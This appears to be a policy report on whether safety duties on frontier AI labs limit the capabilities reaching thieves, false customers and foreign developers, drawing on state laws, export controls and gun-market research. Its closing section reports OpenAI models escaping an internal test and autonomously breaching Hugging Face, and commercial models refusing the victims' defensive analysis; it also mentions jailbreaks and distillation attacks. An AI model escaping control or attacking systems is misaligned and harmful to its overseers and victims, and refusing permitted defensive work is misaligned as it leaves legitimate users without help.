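# Do Duties on Compliant AI Labs Reduce the Capabilities That Reach Non-Compliant Actors?

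## The duties, who they bind, and how capabilities reach other people

Since 2025, California, New York, the European Union and the White House have each issued rules or pledges for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Developers that follow them test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish some account of how they do this. Several companies had made similar promises before any government required them.

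The duties bind only a handful of companies, but much of the harm that the drafters feared would come from others, such as criminal groups breaking into hospital networks, amateurs with a pathogen, or foreign intelligence services. None of these will ever publish a safety framework, so the duties might constrain careful companies without affecting dangerous actors. However, hardly any criminals can train a leading AI model. Any such capabilities they use must come from someone who can, and the companies under the duties usually develop them first. Which consideration matters more depends on how capabilities spread and on what the duties require, since some of them require little.

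A *compliant lab* is a developer that owes such a duty, by law or by its own promise, and tries to meet it. A *non-compliant actor* is anyone who wants a capability and either falls outside the duties or ignores them. (Some of the duties also concern accidents, in which a model escapes the control of the company that made it. There the company is itself the source of the danger, and the doubt does not arise.)

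### Weights and access

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, until the model does its tasks well. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and whoever has it can run the model without the developer's involvement.

A *closed model* is one whose weights the developer keeps. Customers use it through a website, or connect their own software through an interface, and receive only the model's output. The developer receives every request and can refuse it, close the customer's account or switch the model off. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, alter and run. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from full open source, which would also include the training data and code.

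Nearly every control that a company has over a closed model sits between the user and the weights, so releasing the weights removes those controls. Users can cheaply and easily strip out an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it on a little new data (*fine-tuning*), and nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. Licence terms offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's open-weight models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work even though their licence expressly ruled out military use.

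### Four routes

A capability can reach a non-compliant actor in four ways.

*Theft* means taking the weights themselves, by hacking or with an insider's help. The thief then has the same model as the maker, but not the maker's hardware for running it or the staff who understand it.

*False customers* open accounts under invented names or buy access from a reseller. They then either use the model for harm or collect its answers in bulk to train a model of their own. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*, and it is ordinary practice in the industry unless the access breaks the provider's terms.

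*Open release* is the publication of weights by a lab, whether or not it is under a duty. Recipients can download the weights without deceit.

*Independent development* is what happens when somebody else trains a model with the same capability, using their own chips and whatever research is public.

Capabilities gained through one route can spread through another. A developer might distil a closed model through false accounts, do the remaining work with its own research, and publish the result, giving the capability to criminals who could not have done any of those steps themselves.

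### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those that had combined revenue with their affiliates of more than $500 million in the previous year.

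A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against outsiders and insiders, but the statute sets no minimum standard of protection. Every covered developer must publish a report by the time it launches a model, and a large one must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Publishing weights counts as a launch. The act does not forbid a company to release a model that did badly in the company's own assessment, and it does not require a company to check who its customers are.

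Under the act, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation, so a company that has promised in writing to hold back a certain kind of model can face a penalty for breaking the promise. But the company wrote the promise and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class.

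Under the act, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. California therefore might not learn of a stolen model until someone had been hurt. The act is stricter about information that other AI models already provide. It disregards the risk from information that the public can already find in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a rival's downloadable model that would give the same one.

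New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, SB 53. Before that change, an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), had called the New York bill the stronger model because it barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, which California's law does not. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also narrow the class of large developers by defining it by revenue instead of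 computing power.

New York adds a regulator, its Department of Financial Services, which will have power to write and enforce rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office inside the department will administer the act and that the state's Attorney General can also enforce some of its obligations. The office's rules could eventually make New York's security duty more specific than California's.

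### The European code

In July 2025 the European Union published the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that gives companies one way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act binds companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and a company that declines to sign the code must still satisfy the Act by some other means.

The code applies to open-weight and closed models alike. According to Özcan and colleagues, its drafters openly acknowledge that a developer can hardly monitor misuse of a model that runs on other people's machines. For open-weight models, the code therefore concentrates on steps a developer can take before release, such as safeguards, documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model. For the most capable models, it also includes commitments on security against theft. The code thus covers security,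 release and disclosure, which neither the California act nor any US federal measure quite does.

### Washington's accord, its review, and eighteen days of export control

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX-owned xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; an internal team that checks the controls; an outside auditor; and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

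The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, ties the controls to models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That worry is about what a model does on its own and has little to do with who steals a model or buys access to it. The accord's published terms contain no commitment to protect weights, screen customers or withhold a release.

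The voluntary review of models before release is more relevant to the question. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to design a framework under which developers may ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose trusted partners for early use (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that the 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, which comes well before the public release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and has kept it confidential. A coalition objected to the secrecy in a September letter to the president, published by Americans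 for Responsible Innovation (2026). The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models.

Whether the review is voluntary in practice is disputed because of a letter the Commerce Department sent on 12 June, ten days after the order. It required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which opened up their full ability to find and exploit software flaws. One of the letter's two legal grounds was the risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

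Anthropic then switched both models off for all users worldwide. It could not verify users' nationality in real time, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported. Commerce restored access for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. That day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" in a post that appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

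The US government had never applied export controls to providing access to an AI model. The letter worked in the narrow sense that it kept everyone from using the models through Anthropic, including every honest customer. Its legal basis is also shaky. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised in three earlier opinions that remote use of software is not an export, that a bill to change this was still pending in Congress, and that a customer had sued to have the letter set aside.

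*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the episode turned the review into a licensing scheme that is voluntary "in name only", although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Its best evidence is OpenAI's conduct. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it held back the general release until officials agreed to it in July. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events is hard to interpret any other way. Companies within Washington's reach now have strong reasons to accept a delay, while those outside it do not.

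### The labs' own frameworks

Before any of these texts existed, the larger labs had published their own policies, which usually set thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards each threshold would trigger. Such a policy binds only the company that wrote it, but it can cover everything that matters here: how well the company guards its weights, whom it accepts as a customer, and which models it will hold back.

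By mid-2025 the quality of companies' safety frameworks varied a great deal. Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral, the French developer, had published only a scheme for moderating inputs, and that Meta had released its most advanced models with open weights and no public assessment against its own framework. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another released an equivalent one with minimal evaluation. California's law has made these frameworks enforceable for large developers since January 2026, but this only partly solves the problem because the companies still choose the thresholds.

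### Which duty could touch which route

| Duty | Force | Theft | False customers | Open release | Independent development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights | Only if the lab's framework provides for it | Risk summary at release, no ban | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from 1 January 2027 | Through the framework; the regulator may add rules | Only if the lab's framework provides for it | Close to California's approach | No |
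| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding Act | Security commitments for the most capable models | Partly, through safeguards against misuse | Safeguards and documentation beforehand | Only if the developer offers its model in the EU |
| White House Accord | Pledge by six companies | Not directly | Not directly | No limit | No |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary on paper | No | Delays and narrows early access | Apparently outside it | No |
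| Export licence, as in June 2026 | Binding for 18 days, legally contested | No | Yes, by cutting off all users | Untested | No |
| Labs' own frameworks | Promise; enforceable in California against large developers | Yes | Yes, if they include account checks | Yes, for the lab's own models | No |

The last column is nearly empty because a duty on one company, however it is drafted, cannot stop another from doing its own research. At most, it can keep the other company from stealing know-how or distilling the first company's model outputs. How much that slows an independent developer is an empirical question.

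The column for false customers has few entries for a different reason. Lawmakers could require labs to verify their customers, much as banks must, but neither California's act nor the accord does so, and in June 2026 one of the leading labs could not tell a foreign user from an American one. For now, limiting this route depends almost entirely on what each lab chooses to do.

### Three kinds of non-compliant actor

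Individuals and criminal groups cannot train a leading model and mostly cannot steal one, so they depend on models made by others, which they reach through false accounts or downloads. Downloading is easier. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy 2026) recounts how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model did not refuse, but not whether its answer would have worked. The important quantity for this group is the *capability lag*, the time between the first closed model with a given capability and the first that anyone can download. If duties on labs affect criminals at all, they probably delay their access to new capabilities.

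"Non-compliant" is a slightly unfair word for developers outside the jurisdiction. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are ordinary businesses that owe nothing to California or the White House Accord. California's definition of a developer has no geographical limit, but the Attorney General would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no presence in the United States. These firms can train strong models themselves, so closing a route delays them or raises their expenses but seldom denies them the capability. When they publish weights, individuals and criminal groups get the same capabilities.

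State services have money, patience and professional hackers, and they can recruit insiders. The Commerce letter of June 2026 was written with them in mind. A theft that would be far too expensive for a criminal may be worthwhile for a state service, which can also set up false accounts easily. A security duty makes a difference against these services only if the security is very good, whereas a modest standard would stop most criminals. However, a state service that steals weights has strong reasons to keep them to itself, so the theft may not make the capability widely available.

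### Why gun markets are the comparison

Discussions of AI controls already borrow from the argument over guns. MacCarthy quotes the slogan that if guns are outlawed, "only outlaws will have guns", and replies that governments have banned guns anyway, with good results. The American gun trade is a closer parallel than that exchange suggests, because most of its rules are *supply-side controls*, which apply to makers and sellers, while most people who shoot others are not the sellers' customers. A *licensed dealer* has a federal licence to sell guns and must run background checks on buyers and keep sales records. A *trace* links a gun recovered by police to its maker and its first retail sale. A *straw purchase* is a purchase by an eligible buyer for someone legally barred from buying. Licences and traces together have let researchers measure *diversion*, the passage of lawfully made or sold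 goods into illegal hands, and how it changed when the rules for dealers changed. Nobody has comparable records for AI models. The parallel is also imperfect because a stolen gun arms one person at a time, while a stolen model file can arm any number. The gun evidence therefore applies best to false customers, where a seller still decides whom to serve, and least to weights that are already public.

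## The case that duties on compliant labs reduce what others get

Nobody who defends these duties expects a criminal to obey them. The defence starts from where the criminal's tools come from, and it takes the same form for AI models as for guns:

1. Most of the dangerous capability that other people can use begins in a few labs.
2. Duties on those labs make every route out of them slower, more expensive or riskier.
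3. Other sources do not fill the gap before it matters.

If all of this is true, the duties reduce or delay what non-compliant actors obtain. Few writers defend the whole argument. Specialists in weight security, distillation and gun dealing have each worked out the part in their own field.

### Why new capabilities start with a few developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model a developer's performance as $p = f_a(f_h(i))$, where $i$ is the money it spends on computing for training, $f_h$ turns dollars into computing operations, and $f_a$ turns operations into performance. As chips or algorithms improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again. If a dangerous ability appears only above some level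 of performance, the biggest spenders reach it first and the others follow roughly in order of budget.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone shares the same know-how. But the leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their advances secret, which lengthens their lead. The lead shrinks on tasks with a limit on performance, because the leaders can't improve once they reach it. Some dangerous abilities may not need a large model. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which took about $10^{20}$ operations to train, a millionth of the threshold in California's act. They therefore claim only that most dangerous capabilities probably appear first in large general-purpose models.

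Rules for lawful sellers can affect a product only if it passes through those sellers at some point. Guns are a simpler case of this than AI capabilities. Cook and Pollack (2017), in *The Underground Gun Market*, write that, with few exceptions, a licensed dealer made the first retail sale of the guns that criminals use. They compare the underground gun market to the one for Vicodin, a prescription painkiller that is diverted from legal commerce, and contrast it with the market for heroin.

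Cook and Pollack also answer the objection that gun control is hopeless in a country with some 270 million privately owned guns. They argue that the flow of guns matters more than the stock, because offenders have typically had a gun for only a short time before using it. They expect that gun violence would fall to a fraction of its level within six months if the police could somehow block every transaction that arms people barred from owning guns.

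This reply only partly applies to AI. Downloaded models never wear out and the police rarely confiscate them, so the stock does not need replenishing. The flow of new models still matters because they can do more harm than older ones and defenders have had less time to prepare for them.

### How a duty adds friction

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explained in 2024 why a lab should guard its weights above all. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone who wants to reproduce such weights also needs the data and the algorithms. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand *tokens* (fragments of words). If a lab prevents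 the theft, the would-be thief therefore has to pay for the training and obtain the data and algorithms as well.

Weights are also easier to protect than a lab's other secrets. They fill terabytes, and most work with a model does not require free access to the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. However, RAND notes that securing particular copies of the weights has no value once the developer has published the model.

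On false customers, the main advocate of this view is Anthropic, which has had to deal with them. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed large copying campaigns by three Chinese labs. The paper argues that distillation gives a rival powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent work, and that the rapid progress of such labs depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It also rejects the common inference that this progress proves American limits on chip exports useless, because copying at scale needs advanced chips too. The limits therefore restrict both ordinary training and distillation. On this account, customer checks and chip controls support each other. Anthropic adds that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

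Anthropic has a commercial interest in this interpretation and has long supported chip controls. It also does not estimate how large the "significant part" is, and the delay that customer checks can cause depends on that size.

A developer that doesn't publish a model's weights keeps control of the model, which makes its capabilities harder for others to get. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both open-weight and closed models for hacking ability, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication ends this control permanently. Neither California's act nor the White House accord requires labs to withhold dangerous weights, so this part of the case depends on the labs' own frameworks.

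Gun scholars have long studied how friction affects buyers. Cook (2018), in *Gun Markets*, counts search time and other transaction costs as part of a gun's availability, alongside its price. Cook and Pollack want policy to raise those costs for dangerous people while keeping gun ownership convenient for most adults. Braga (2026), in *How Criminals Get Their Guns*, describes underground markets with so few buyers and sellers that access depends on whom an offender knows, and thinks police can exploit this.

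In *Oregon needs to stop the flow of illegal guns*, Daniel Webster argues that states should license and inspect gun dealers because traffickers look for licensed dealers who will sell them guns in quantity. In testimony to the US Senate, he described criminals who distrust sellers they do not know, struggle to find a supplier and pay well above the legal price.

In the AI case, a reseller of accounts plays the role of a straw purchaser. It is uncertain how much of the friction that Braga describes carries over. Caulkins (2026), in *A budding science of illegal markets*, compared a range of illegal markets and found that many of their features come from the particular good or the policy around it, rather than from illegality itself. The friction may be very small for a model file already in circulation.

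Friction on one route also matters less when other routes are open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a constant rate per year at which it delivers an adequate substitute for the withheld model. An actor who tries several routes gets the capability from whichever delivers first, so the rates add up and the expected wait is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \sum_j \lambda_j .$$

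Suppose a capability reaches non-compliant actors through theft at a rate of 0.5 a year and through all other routes combined at the same rate. The expected wait before they get it is one year, and perfect security against theft doubles it. If the rate is 0.1 for theft and 0.9 for the other routes, perfect security adds only about six weeks. A lab could do everything RAND recommends and make almost no difference if a competitor has published something equivalent.

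### A strong claim and a modest one

This report has not yet specified what the duties are supposed to achieve. The strong claim is that they keep the dangerous capability from ever reaching non-compliant actors. The modest claim is that they delay it, reduce the number of actors who get it, or make it more expensive for them.

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, attributes the strong claim to a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. They propose tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models so that terrorists and other malicious actors never get AI they could use to cause a catastrophe. Toner adds that many other people who talk about nonproliferation, when pressed, want something closer to a delay of a year or two.

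The strong claim is hard to reconcile with the economics that support the first premise. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, a permanent barrier would have to cover more and smaller developers every year. Toner compares this to a world where the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until ordinary soil contained enough, and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Pilz and colleagues say only that oversight of the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

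Most of the other authors also make the modest claim. RAND accepts that someone with enough computing power, data and skill can reproduce a model without stealing it. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public in April 2026, it expected many other companies to develop models of that class within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. AISI makes an even narrower claim, which covers only hacking ability. It measured a lag of four to seven months there and does not know whether the lag will last.

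None of the gun scholars promises to disarm criminals. Cook thinks there is enough evidence "to rule out the extreme version of the futility argument", but many rules could still fail. Cook and Pollack warn that the market adapts, so a regulation can redirect trafficking without keeping a gun from anyone dangerous. Braga measures success by a higher "effective price" for new guns. Webster goes furthest by claiming an effect on gun crime as well as on how criminals get guns, but he too claims only a reduction.

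The words "fewer of them" in the modest claim matter because withholding a model restrains some groups more than others. Commey treats sophisticated adversaries and opportunists separately. If a capability is worth $q$ to a group that finds substitutes at rate $\lambda$, immediate public release adds $q e^{-\lambda t}$ to what the group can expect to have at time $t$. With Commey's illustrative rates, after one year release adds 39 percent of the capability's full value for sophisticated adversaries, 50 percent for ordinary defenders, and nearly all of it for opportunists. Withholding a model therefore does most to restrain amateurs and small criminals, and it can deny more to defenders than to a foreign intelligence service.

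### What the time is for

A delay is useful only if somebody uses it. Toner gives the fullest account of how to use it, while arguing against strict nonproliferation. She calls the period between the first models with a dangerous capability and that capability's general spread an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, but most attackers cannot do it yet.

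Toner would use the buffer for large projects, many of which involve no AI. For cyber attacks, her examples include teaching the operators of power grids and similar systems what to expect, helping them rebuild their security, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad vaccines. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in either field.

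She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can delay its end, for example by continuing the practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years. Better forecasting can make it start earlier, for example through *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. This gives the disclosure rules in California and New York a purpose beyond blocking routes to non-compliant actors. A published risk assessment doesn't prevent theft, but hospitals and utilities can use it to decide what to prepare for. However, California's act requires the report only by launch, so the public may get no warning before then.

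*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar position by tracing how harm comes about. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Rules for labs act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the rest through avoidance, defence and remedy. Against fraudulent emails that target a company's staff, avoidance means making staff names and contact details harder to find, defence means training people to recognise the emails, and remedy means limiting the damage after a break-in.

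They turn to adaptation because controlling capabilities becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and because it blocks good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses all questions about virology, for example, can't help medical students with the subject. They still want to keep controls on the labs, as do Özcan and colleagues, who insist that preparation must reinforce the governance of models, not replace it.

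At least one lab has tried to use a delay in this way. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 industry partners so they could strengthen their defences before others had similar tools. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, thinks arrangements like this could turn the lag of open models into an advantage, but asks who counts as a defender.

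Commey states what such a head start needs in order to work. The chosen defenders must finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at rate $\mu$, adversaries find substitutes at rate $\lambda_S$ and the public release comes at time $\tau$, the probability of this is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

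With Commey's illustrative rate for adversaries of 0.95 a year and a window of six months, defenders who need six months on average succeed about 52 percent of the time, and those who need a year succeed about 32 percent of the time. So the speed of hospitals, software vendors and water companies matters as much as anything the lab does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts at such resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

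Toner admits that the plan may fail if progress is so fast that several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people, leaving out AI systems that escape human control.

### What would show that a premise is false

The claim about origins would be false if dangerous capabilities regularly appeared first, or at the same time, in labs that have no duties or in small specialised models far below the legal thresholds. Comparing the dates on which models first pass a given test would show whether this happens. The gun version of the claim has a similar weakness, because home-made guns never pass through a dealer as finished weapons. According to *Privately made firearm in the US* (2026), police recovered 1,629 of these guns at crime scenes in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023.

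The claim about friction would be false if tighter rules made it no harder or more expensive for non-compliant actors to get AI capabilities. For example, the leading labs might verify their customers properly, only for resellers to offer the same access at the same price within days. Or labs with strong security might lose their weights as often as labs with weak security. The equivalent for guns would be if criminals paid the same prices and carried guns that were just as new after the rules for dealers became stricter.

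The modest claim, about the lag, is harder to test than the strong one, because nobody can observe how long the lag would have been without the duties. A single case of a terrorist group with a forbidden capability would refute the strong claim. Refuting the modest claim would require seeing open-weight models keep pace with closed ones even after labs had cut off most theft and distillation, since the duties would then have delayed nothing. Even a steady lag would not support the premise if defenders always needed longer than that to protect themselves. Whether AISI's four to seven months is long enough therefore depends on how long a typical hospital or utility takes to fix a reported flaw, which would be the useful thing to measure.

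## The case that such duties bind only those who obey

The argument that restrictions bind only those who obey them dates back to at least 1764, when the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria criticised laws that forbid people to carry arms. He wrote that such laws disarm only people who would not commit crimes anyway, since a man willing to murder will not respect a minor rule about weapons. He added that they help attackers, because it takes less courage to attack someone unarmed. Thomas Jefferson copied the passage into a notebook and is often wrongly credited with it, according to Monticello's *Laws that forbid the carrying of arms...(Spurious Quotation)*.

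The short form of this argument is the slogan "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns". An AI version appeared in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, and US officials began to consider restricting Chinese models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander words it as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers from accessing them". A coalition of about 200 smaller technology companies told officials much the same, according to The Week's *AI*.

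The slogan combines three claims: the people a law binds are not the dangerous ones, closing one source sends people to another, and restrictions take tools away from defenders. Each claim can be true without the others, so each needs a separate answer.

### The people whom a law binds are not the dangerous ones

This claim is right about bans on *using* a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that criminals will use open-weight models for cyber and biological attacks, but he writes that forbidding American businesses to use them would do nothing about this, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

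Beccaria, however, was discussing a rule for people who carry weapons, while the duties on labs apply to makers. The claim is a strong objection to these duties only where the maker is beyond the law's reach or has already published the weights.

MacCarthy thinks a ban on open-weight models as a class would be a terrible idea, but he wants the government to test all highly capable models and ban the ones that fail. He gives Peng two answers. First, people break most prohibitions, including those on copyright infringement and child pornography, and governments keep them anyway. Second, a ban can apply to the places where people obtain and run models, such as Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing them, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A banned model would survive underground, but ordinary companies would not want to look for it there.

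This works less well for a file that people can pass to each other privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Removing it from Hugging Face would not stop anyone who already had a copy from sharing it. Running it is harder because it needs far more memory than a home computer has. A small group would probably have to rent machines from companies that US law can reach, but those companies would first have to recognise the model on a customer's rented machine, which is difficult if the customer has altered it. Smaller models can also avoid the need for rented machines. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free tools already run compressed models on consumer hardware.

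A hosting ban would therefore stop companies and casual misusers, obstruct some small criminal groups, and barely affect a state service. MacCarthy's comparison with child pornography also has a limit. Every copy of those images does harm, so removing copies reduces the harm in proportion, but a single surviving copy of a dangerous model could supply a whole criminal trade.

The ban would also need a legal basis. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, explains that freely published software generally falls outside US export rules. The law that gives the president emergency economic powers exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. MacCarthy's version would probably need a new act of Congress, which he wants in any case.

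MacCarthy admits that hosts, developers and customers outside the United States are the real gap, and he proposes to close it by cooperating with China. He would make access to the American market depend on passing the tests, which would give Chinese companies a reason to take part. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* backs the same condition for all models and points out that China already screens models, though for political content, before allowing them on its own market.

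Beijing may have its own reasons to hold some models back. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging policy under which basic models would be free to all, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. If that policy takes hold, some developers whom American law can't reach will be under a duty that China has imposed for its own security.

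### Closing one source sends people to another

Gomes gives the fullest version of this argument. When a government or company restricts access and offers no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, countries without advanced chips to depend more on foreign cloud services, and demand to move to providers outside Western rules. Activity then moves to places where hardly anybody can audit it. A restriction could therefore reduce what regulators can see more than it reduces the risk.

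The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Gomes cites a smuggling network, since broken up by the US Department of Justice, that moved at least $160 million of export-controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Both findings confirm that people evade restrictions, but neither shows how many chips or users the restrictions stopped, so it is impossible to tell whether evasion undid a tenth of the effect or all of it. Office workers who ignore an employer's rule are also a poor guide to how criminals would seek a model that nobody sells.

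Gomes's conclusion is more moderate than the slogan that such duties bind only those who obey. In Gomes's view, monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people on systems that can be audited. Gomes would also put new duties on hardware. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines, and lose some functions if they missed a periodic check. This is itself a demanding supply-side control, and Gomes accepts that older chips would keep running for years without it.

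Stout, who writes on technology policy, applies the claim to export controls. He argues that these are most likely to work on bulky equipment that officials can trace, and that even then they "buy time" at best. Model weights are much harder to control because cheap copies are already all over the world. He cites a study which found that a 2007 US rule on exports to China cut the targeted imports in the short term but led the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents in the same technologies. He thinks limits on AI chips are having a similar effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser agree that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but they think the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition.

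The objection that controls only delay non-compliant actors is weaker than it sounds, because most defenders of duties on labs would be content with delay. It matters more how good the substitute for a restricted model is and how soon it arrives. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might give Chinese open models a big boost. But people who switch still lose capability if the substitute is worse. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports results from a US government test of whether models can build working attacks on software flaws. Anthropic's withheld Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's strongest model and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public one. Chinese models of the time also lagged behind Mythos Preview.

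That advantage may not last. Stout takes Kimi K3 as a sign that open-weight models may now trail closed ones by quarters rather than years. US officials say Moonshot built Kimi K3 by copying an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies. Home-made guns pose the same problem for rules on gun dealers.

### Restriction disarms defenders

The best evidence for this claim comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An autonomous AI system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2,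 a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) bases its main objection on this case. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, while the victim had to use models with refusals in place, so the defender had worse tools than the attacker. The law firm concludes that vendor safeguards "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". It adds that vendors regularly refuse security testing even when the tester has written permission, which leaves local open-weight models as the only reliable option.

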